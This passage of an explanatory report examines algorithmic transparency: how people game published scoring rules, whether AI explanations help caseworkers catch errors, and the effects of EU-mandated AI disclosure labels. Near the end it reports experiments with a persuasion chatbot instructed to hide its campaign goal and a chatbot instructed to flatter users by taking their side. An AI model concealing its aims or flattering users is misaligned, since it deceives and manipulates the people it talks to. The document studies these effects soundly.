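Critics who think transparency can be worse than secrecy point out that people change what they write and do when they know outsiders will see it, and that the change is not always an improvement.

### Openness without honesty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpted from her BBC Reith Lectures, separates secrecy from deception. Openness ends secrecy, but an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead people. Openness may even encourage dishonesty, because people may write less truthfully when they know that everything they write will become public. One of her examples is a head teacher who writes a bland, uninformative reference. The vague safety warnings in many model cards may have a similar cause, since a company that describes a specific danger gives its critics something to quote.

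O'Neill also argues that information builds trust only if people can check it, and that publishing many documents does not help someone who can't question the people who wrote them. She prefers "intelligent accountability", in which institutions answer to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence. For an AI system, that could mean a specialist auditor who reports to the public.

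Her evidence for the harm is thin. She notes that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as openness, but she also argues that opinion polls are a poor guide to whether people really trust less. Her argument applies better to prose than to measurements, because an organisation cannot easily make an error rate bland, although it can still pick a flattering one.

### Experts who must explain themselves to outsiders

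In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that O'Neill underestimates the harm. Experts overseen by the public have to justify themselves to people outside their field. But many of their real reasons make sense only to other experts, and some are hard to put into words, as when a good paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow, which can distort their work as well as their reports.

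Nguyen describes three ways experts can respond to this pressure, using the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public funder. Members of Congress criticised it for supporting plays that sold few tickets. An expert could go on choosing plays on merit and invent other reasons for the public. If outsiders can check those reasons, the expert might consider only plays likely to sell reasonably well and pick the best of them. Or the expert might start choosing plays for their ticket sales, which Nguyen considers the most damaging response because it replaces expert judgement altogether.

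A measure that outsiders understand can penalise success. The US State Department rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty has fewer traffickers to convict, so it appears to be failing.

Something similar could happen to caseworkers who use AI. An experienced caseworker may sense that a risk score is wrong but struggle to explain why. If the agency demands a written reason for every override, following the score becomes the safer choice.

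Nguyen's clearest examples involve simple measures tied to money or rankings, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from openness and how much from the reward. He also accepts that unexplained judgement can hide bias, as it may have done at DUO, where the caseworkers' choices made the disparity worse. Nguyen thinks having other experts do the checking reduces the harm, but it will not satisfy someone who distrusts the whole profession.

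### How people game a published rule

Gaming means changing your behaviour to get a better decision without deserving one. In an invented example, an employment agency wants to pay a weekly bonus to keen jobseekers and measures keenness by the number of applications they send. It publishes the rule:

bonus = β × applications

Someone who would naturally send x₀ applications can send more, but each extra one is more tiresome than the last. If sending x applications costs ½c(x − x₀)² in effort, the person does best by sending

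x = x₀ + β / c

Beyond that point, another application takes more effort than it is worth. This is a simplified version of the model of gaming in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025).

Anna and Ben are equally keen and would each naturally send 10 applications. But Anna uses a chatbot to write hers, so her c is 1 and Ben's is 3:

| | Anna | Ben | Gap in bonus |
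|---|---|---|---|
| Extra applications at £6 each | 6 | 2 | |
| Extra bonus | £36 | £12 | £24 |
| Extra applications at £3 each | 3 | 1 | |
| Extra bonus | £9 | £3 | £6 |

The agency meant to pay them the same, but it rewards Anna for her chatbot. If everyone could send extra applications equally easily, all the bonuses would rise by the same amount and the agency could subtract it. The measure becomes less accurate because some people can game it more easily than others. The agency can limit the damage by giving less weight to anything people can easily change, since halving the payment cuts the gap to a quarter.

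An institution could also reward something it wants people to do anyway, such as completing a useful course. People who respond to the rule then become better candidates rather than gaming it. This works for exams and perhaps for loans, but not for a poverty score, because no government wants people to become poorer to qualify.

Publishing a rule can also put pressure on people who do not want to cheat. In the Kenyan experiment described below, people who made more calls to numbers outside their contacts tended to have lower incomes. A lender that published such a pattern might push borrowers to stop making innocent calls. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) calls this kind of influence the "disciplinary power" of algorithmic transparency.

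### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a poverty score, called Sisbén, to decide who could get certain state benefits. The score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100 and was based on about two dozen questions on topics such as housing, schooling and income. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Local governments conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

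Some time after July 1997, the national government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. From 1998, noticeably more people scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the difference grew over time. There was no sudden drop at 47 when the same score was calculated from household surveys, in which nobody gained by appearing poor.

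One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but all scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom fell below the cutoff. They roughly estimate that cheating changed the scores of three million people and cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of those people may have needed the help.

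The timing strongly suggests that releasing the formula made cheating easier. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close, which is consistent with politicians trading low scores for votes. The drop seemed smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organisations, although that evidence is weaker. But the government had given the formula to the officials who handled the data, not to the public. Colombia's experience is therefore a reason not to give a formula to people who can alter the records. We cannot tell from it whether full publication would have made things worse, since a better-informed public might have caught some of the cheating.

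The government kept the formula secret when it introduced a new version of the score in 2003. The Colombian digital rights group Karisma (2025) reports that the classification algorithm is still confidential, and that the national planning department designs and runs the system and controls its database. In a joint submission to a UN expert on poverty, Karisma and the campaign group Privacy International complained that people had no adequate way to challenge their classification, and called for independent audits.

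The government could have published results without the formula. Charts showing how many people in each municipality received each score would have exposed the drop at 47, at least until officials learned to spread out the false scores.

### A phone app in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment to measure how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by publishing its rule. Their app recorded how 1,557 people in and around Nairobi used their phones, but not the content of their calls or messages. It imitated apps that lend money according to phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead.

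The researchers first recorded people's normal behaviour, then offered small payments for changing one habit at a time, such as three Kenyan shillings for each text sent. This let them estimate how easily people could change each habit. According to figures in an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the number of texts people sent was about 17 times easier to change than the number of calls they made.

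The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator, while others were told only the goal. The standard formula for income raised the score for outgoing calls and lowered it for outgoing texts. People who could not see the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, which lowered their score. Those who could see it tended to do the opposite, although both changes were too noisy to be conclusive.

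Revealing the standard formulas made them 23% less accurate. The researchers also tested formulas designed to anticipate gaming. For income, this meant cutting the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters but the weight on calls by only about an eighth. With these formulas, the loss from transparency was 9.3%, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

These losses came on top of predictions that were already poor. In the 2020 version, the typical error was $4.00 before anyone saw a formula, while the average weekly payment was about $3. Phone use explained roughly 2% of the differences in income. A lender with better information about borrowers might lose less by publishing its rule, but people might also find better tricks if they had years to practise and larger loans at stake. The harm would also fall unevenly, since the people who were best at gaming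 found it 2.5 times easier than those who were worst at it.

Regulators can also use the method to test claims that transparency would ruin a system. Before revealing anything, an organisation can measure how easily people change each habit and use this to estimate the loss. However, the estimates may be too low. For all the goals combined, the 2020 version predicted a loss of at most 4%, but the actual loss was about 8%.

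### Secrecy as a conflict of interest

An organisation that warns about gaming may have other reasons to want secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this with an idea from economics. A principal relies on an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. They regard public bodies and, to varying degrees, private companies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. Secrecy can protect a good system from gaming, but it can also hide bias, waste or a lack of effort. The agent benefits either way, so it should not decide whether secrecy is justified.

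Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The system uses an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change to improve their chances.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

The first condition certainly held in Kenya. DUO had some reason to keep the weight on distance secret, because a dishonest student could have registered at an address further from their parents. But hardly anyone would change their course to avoid a house visit, and nobody can change their age. So DUO could have published and defended its weights for vocational students at little risk. Outsiders also can't game a system's goals, its training data or the choice of model, because the developer chooses them.

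Cofone and Strandburg would have organisations first disclose error rates and results for different groups, which they think would not help cheats or competitors. If these showed a large gap between groups, or far more errors of one kind than another, the organisation would have to disclose more unless it could justify keeping the rest secret. In the invented benefits agency from earlier, the gap in false positive rates would be a good reason to ask for more. The agency might then have to publish part of its rule and show all of it to an auditor.

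This is a better answer to the gaming defence than denying that gaming happens. It accepts that losses like the one found in Kenya can happen, but makes the organisation prove that such a loss is likely in its own case. However, it depends on reliable error rates, which an agency may not have. Companies could also object that they are agents of their shareholders, not of the public. Limiting access to insiders is safe only if they have nothing to gain from the results, which was not true of Colombia's local officials.

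Showing a rule only to auditors still leaves the person affected at a disadvantage, because an auditor can find that a system is fair overall without telling someone like Maureen which fact about her to dispute.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Publishing the data behind a system can expose the people whose records it contains. Publishing summary figures instead avoids much of this problem. An organisation can also run an outsider's analysis on data it is not allowed to share, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined its welfare model.

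Companies argue that if they had to reveal their systems, competitors could copy them and nobody would invest in new ones. Cofone and Strandburg think this argument is weak when a government builds a system itself or pays a company to design one, because the public has already covered the cost. The argument is more plausible for products sold to many customers. However, competitors can usually work out a trade secret eventually by taking a product apart, but they can hardly do that with a scoring system that an organisation runs in private. The system could therefore stay secret for much longer than the company needs to recover its investment.

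Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. If an airport published its exact criteria for extra screening, terrorists could choose people who do not meet them. The airport could still publish how often it searches different groups and let an independent body inspect the criteria.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

Demanding too much transparency could also do harm by keeping a good system out of use. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. We expect judges to give reasons, but not to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to resemble the reasons people give each other, and think some proposals for explainable AI would require more than is necessary or helpful.

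Günther and Kasirzadeh replied that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations. Self-driving cars show why it might be. If a driver misses a stop sign, we can usually guess the cause, such as distraction or poor visibility. But a few stickers can make an image recognition system misread a sign that any driver would understand, and engineers may have to examine the system's workings to prevent the next mistake. A biased algorithm can also affect more people than a biased official, who handles only some of the cases. DUO applied the same formula to every student who received the grant.

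These are good reasons to examine algorithms closely, but human decision-makers need scrutiny too. An agency that publishes error rates for its software could also publish them for its caseworkers, so that the public could see whether replacing one with the other would be an improvement.

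## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Agencies often use software to advise caseworkers rather than replace them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Amsterdam stressed that inspectors, not its algorithm, decided whether a holiday let was illegal. Human oversight protects people only if staff notice when the software is wrong. Explanations are meant to help them do this. If the explanations don't help, a caseworker may have to answer for a mistake that they had little chance of catching.

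### How to isolate the effect of an explanation

In a typical experiment, people make a series of decisions with known correct answers, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Some work alone, some see an AI system's prediction, and some see the prediction with an explanation. If these groups got 60%, 74% and 75% of their answers right, a company could truthfully report that its explainable system raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though the prediction alone accounted for 14 of them. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare the two groups that saw the prediction.

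Even this comparison can mislead when the AI is right more often than people are, because anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best human-AI team, so people in those studies could have done better still by accepting every prediction.

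Researchers therefore also need to look separately at right and wrong advice. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

where a is the share of the AI's advice that is right, f is the share of right advice that people follow, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. An explanation that simply makes people more trusting raises f and lowers r. If the AI is usually right, accuracy goes up anyway. An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad should raise f without lowering r, or raise r without lowering f. Human oversight depends mainly on r, because people who rarely reject wrong advice are not much of a safeguard. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

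### Small gains in the pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people had to classify something. People who saw AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone, but only 0.09 better than people who saw the predictions without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, the first gain would lift an average participant to about the 70th percentile, and the second to about the 54th.

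Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or participants excluded afterwards. The added gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four studies were high-risk, but without them the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

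The kind of explanation did not clearly matter. The effect on accuracy was 0.11 for feature attribution, which divides a score among its factors, 0.07 for showing similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. Haag found that these differences could easily be due to chance. The analysis covers only the accuracy of decisions, so explanations might still save time or teach people something they can use later.

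In a broader synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

It mattered much more who was better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

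| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew about birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong. On the reviews, people did little better than chance on their own and sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. This suggests that explanations can't easily replace an overseer's own knowledge of the task. An agency that wants human oversight to work may benefit more from experienced staff than from a better display.

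Most of the experiments in that synthesis used older kinds of AI. For generative AI, which produces text or images, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. The pattern was much the same: people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. This time, explanations went with larger gains over people working alone. But that result cannot show what explanations add to predictions, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

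### More confidence and more trust

Experiments show how explanations can affect people without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that required them to work out a missing picture. The students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step.

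| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The experiment was very small, and the students had already settled on an answer before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. But Cohen and colleagues found much the same when they showed everything at once to another 100 students, who worked on puzzles for which the AI was right 60% of the time. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and those with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding any kind of extra information to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

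Language models can also write more or less persuasive explanations, whether or not the prediction is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short profile and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

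None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. Neutral explanations had the clearest effect on how often people followed the AI, which was significantly more often than with no explanation. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive, but the effect tapered off for the most persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them overdone. Much of the increase in following the AI came from cases in which it was wrong. This would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

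Explanations may also change whom people hold responsible. In an online experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, found that explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI, but also increased it indirectly by making people trust the AI's competence more and shift responsibility towards it. This complicates the use of explanations to support accountability, since a caseworker who feels less responsible for a decision has less reason to check it.

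### Used cars and the value of agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured people's responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. They asked 240 people who had some experience of buying used cars, but were not professional dealers, whether the prices in online listings were reasonable. An AI model had assessed each car from its photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, and some saw both.

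Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate verdicts. The table shows where the gains came from. Each row combines two of the four groups, and the accuracy figures are calculated with the formula above.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62.4% |
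| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65.4% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% | 62.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% | 65.0% |

With explanations, people followed more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a small drop that could be chance. The separate verdicts made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Both explanations and separate verdicts raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the gain from explanations would have shrunk from about 3 points to about 1, and the separate verdicts would have made people slightly less accurate.

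People seem to have taken agreement between the AI's two separate verdicts as proof that it was right. When the verdicts agreed, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice if they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% if they could not. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, showing this to people made almost no difference.

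All four groups scored below 75%, the score someone would have got by accepting all the AI's advice. People let through about six in ten of the AI's mistakes, with or without an explanation, so having a person check the advice may add little protection. An agency may still need a person who can be questioned about a decision.

### When an explanation makes mistakes easier to see

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from tasks where people can use them to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

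One study used mazes to test whether explanations improve people's decisions. Participants had to pick the correct exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following a line is much easier than solving a maze that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but did not help, since people had to trace them through the maze themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer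 wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

Anyone can see that a route through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall, but errors in a risk score are harder to spot. If the explanation for flagging a student is that she lives close to her parents, a caseworker can check the distance, but the distance may be correct and the suspicion still false, and somebody has to investigate to find that out. The researchers also designed their explanations to always expose the AI's mistakes, whereas an explanation in real use may be as wrong as the prediction it comes with.

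By the same reasoning, a caseworker whose agency assigns too many files gains little by checking the AI's advice. The agency could try to make people think before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that tested such measures, including making people wait. People then followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed right advice less often. They did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

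Explanations also helped in one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with answers from ChatGPT that were right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI alone. The explanations helped students tell good advice from bad. Students who saw them followed 89.2% of the right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who didn't, and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 27.5%.

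One likely reason is that students could compare a written argument directly with the written question, but had to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. That cannot be the whole reason, because explanations written by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Each group had 20 students and everyone answered the same ten questions, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even the most successful group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

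### Whether people can learn when to trust an AI

People might get better at using explanations if they found out when the AI had been wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback to any participants.

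When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero or negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results would make sense if people need experience to learn which explanations go with mistakes.

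This evidence comes only from comparing different studies, none of which randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others not. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is a reason for caution, because explanations did not help even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. But participants made only 20 decisions after a short practice round, which may not be enough to learn much.

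Benefits agencies struggle to get good feedback because they rarely learn about the fraud they missed. Caseworkers who find out only about the cases they suspected could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Feeling fairly treated

An explanation that does not make a decision more accurate might still be valuable if it makes people feel fairly treated. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied this in a laboratory with an algorithm that divided goods between people. Explaining the standards behind the algorithm did not make it seem fairer. Explaining the outcome made the division seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others.

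Letting people change the result consistently helped. When they redistributed the goods to suit their circumstances, they discovered that no division would be perfect. Lee and colleagues also credit the human element this brought to the final decision.

This supports the critics who want people to have power over a decision as well as information about it. But a student accused of fraud cannot bargain over her grant the way people sharing out goods can bargain with each other. The nearest equivalent for her would be a chance to speak before the agency decides, or an appeal that can reverse the decision. The study also measured how fair the process seemed, not how fair it was. Someone who learns from an explanation that a decision was unfair should think less of the decision.

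### What a trial in a real agency could show

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, who may not behave like professionals. The 2024 synthesis found no significant difference between kinds of participants, but in 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than others did. Professionals know more about their work, which should help them spot mistakes, but they also have deadlines and managers, and might stop reading explanations after a few months. A single session cannot show which of these matters more. Accepting bad advice in these experiments also had no real consequences for other people, such as losing a grant.

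A large randomised trial inside an agency would answer most of these questions. For perhaps a year, some caseworkers would see only the software's recommendation, while others would also see an explanation. Half of each group would regularly learn how their cases had turned out. The agency would then compare how often caseworkers in each group followed right recommendations and rejected wrong ones, with separate results for different groups of claimants. It could also ask claimants whether they had understood the decision and whether anyone had corrected a mistake.

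To know which recommendations were right, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including those that neither the software nor the caseworker flagged as suspicious. Suppose caseworkers normally reject 40% of wrong recommendations, and explanations would raise this to 45%. By the usual statistical standards, the agency would need about 1,500 wrong recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. The used-car experiment included only 960 decisions with wrong advice in total. If the software is right 75% of the time, the agency would have to investigate about 6,000 claims per group, and more in practice, because decisions by the same caseworker tend to be similar.

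## Whether notices that AI was used change what people think and do

The simplest disclosure about AI is a notice such as "AI-generated" or "You are talking to a chatbot". Unlike an explanation of a single output, it gives no reasons. Lawmakers hope that people who see such a notice will judge for themselves how much to trust what they are reading or hearing.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union has made such notices compulsory under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who has to do what:

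| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Tell people from the start that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Help with standard editing; source code |
| Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | |
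| Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Label them visibly or audibly | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Label it | Text that someone has properly reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |

The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50* also exempts some systems used to fight crime. Someone who makes a deepfake for private amusement does not have to label it. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. National authorities enforce most of the rules, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

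The Commission says that telling people they are talking to AI will help them make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust". Experiments can test whether it does.

### The price of admitting it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in each experiment when someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

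Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its work. In their own account of the research, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann report that evaluators with a positive view of technology reacted slightly less strongly. In later work, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they attribute the loss to a sense that people who use AI are departing from normal practice, less committed and less authentic. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar penalty among 547 people, even for messages that AI had only helped to write.

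Trusting someone less after learning that they used AI can be reasonable. A student who expected her professor to read her essay learns something relevant if a notice tells her that AI read it instead. But the loss of trust gives people who use AI a reason not to disclose it.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, so staying silent is risky. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust in someone by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. Silence then loses more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above two thirds, and that chance will often be much lower. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, participants who were not told about the AI did not suspect it. Those who were told at the outset found the messages less credible and retained 17% less of the information.

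A compulsory notice removes the choice of whether to disclose only if somebody enforces it. Otherwise the penalty for disclosing falls only on honest people. Partial enforcement may even increase that penalty, judging by an experiment described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and told them that AI had written some or all of them. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

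Article 50 would not require the professor or the designer to tell students or clients anything in most of these situations. It also lets a newspaper avoid the label by having an editor check the text. That is a sensible incentive if editors really check, but a regulator has to find out whether they do.

### How disclosure affects the person disclosing

People may also behave differently once they have disclosed something. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

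Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was kept secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough, and their own estimates were a little over a dollar higher when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure therefore helped the advisers and hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

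Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a financial interest may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, and may also feel that the warning permits them to be less scrupulous. A publisher who labels an article "AI-generated" could similarly feel less obliged to check it. But the comparison is loose, because the advisers had a financial reason to mislead and many people who use AI do not.

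There is some direct evidence that people make different things when they expect an AI label. Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity* describes a study in which people who expected their use of AI to be disclosed made images that others rated as more novel but less attractive. The effect largely disappeared when they expected experts to judge their work.

### Labels on arguments

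In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

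Most people believed the label they saw, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. The AI label did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, though the label could plausibly have reduced the rise by up to about 2 points. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. However, older people responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human label.

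Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds because of it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after people saw the argument.

The result has held up with a newer model and a live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They ran the experiment in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect:

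| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label, before and during the chat | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. That cannot fully explain the earlier result, because only 31% of the people whom Gallegos and colleagues showed an unlabelled message thought that AI had written it. The label therefore gave many readers new information but still made no clear difference. A more general explanation is that an argument backed by evidence is about equally convincing whoever wrote it.

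The longer notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. It halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, and it also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. This matters for accountability because the notice drew attention to the people behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor, could be a model. But a campaign could lie about its aims, so they want such notices to be binding and open to audit. The effect might also fade as people get used to the notices.

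A more specific warning does not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not significantly change how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The study could not rule out a small benefit on these measures.

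The results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the particular chatbot's purpose, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used a general warning banner that people could assume applied to somebody else. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that the banner did not stop people from feeling understood, which may be how flattery works.

### Labels on images and news

People treat an image, unlike an argument, as evidence that something happened. If they learn that AI made it, most of that evidence disappears. As this would suggest, labels work better on images than on arguments.

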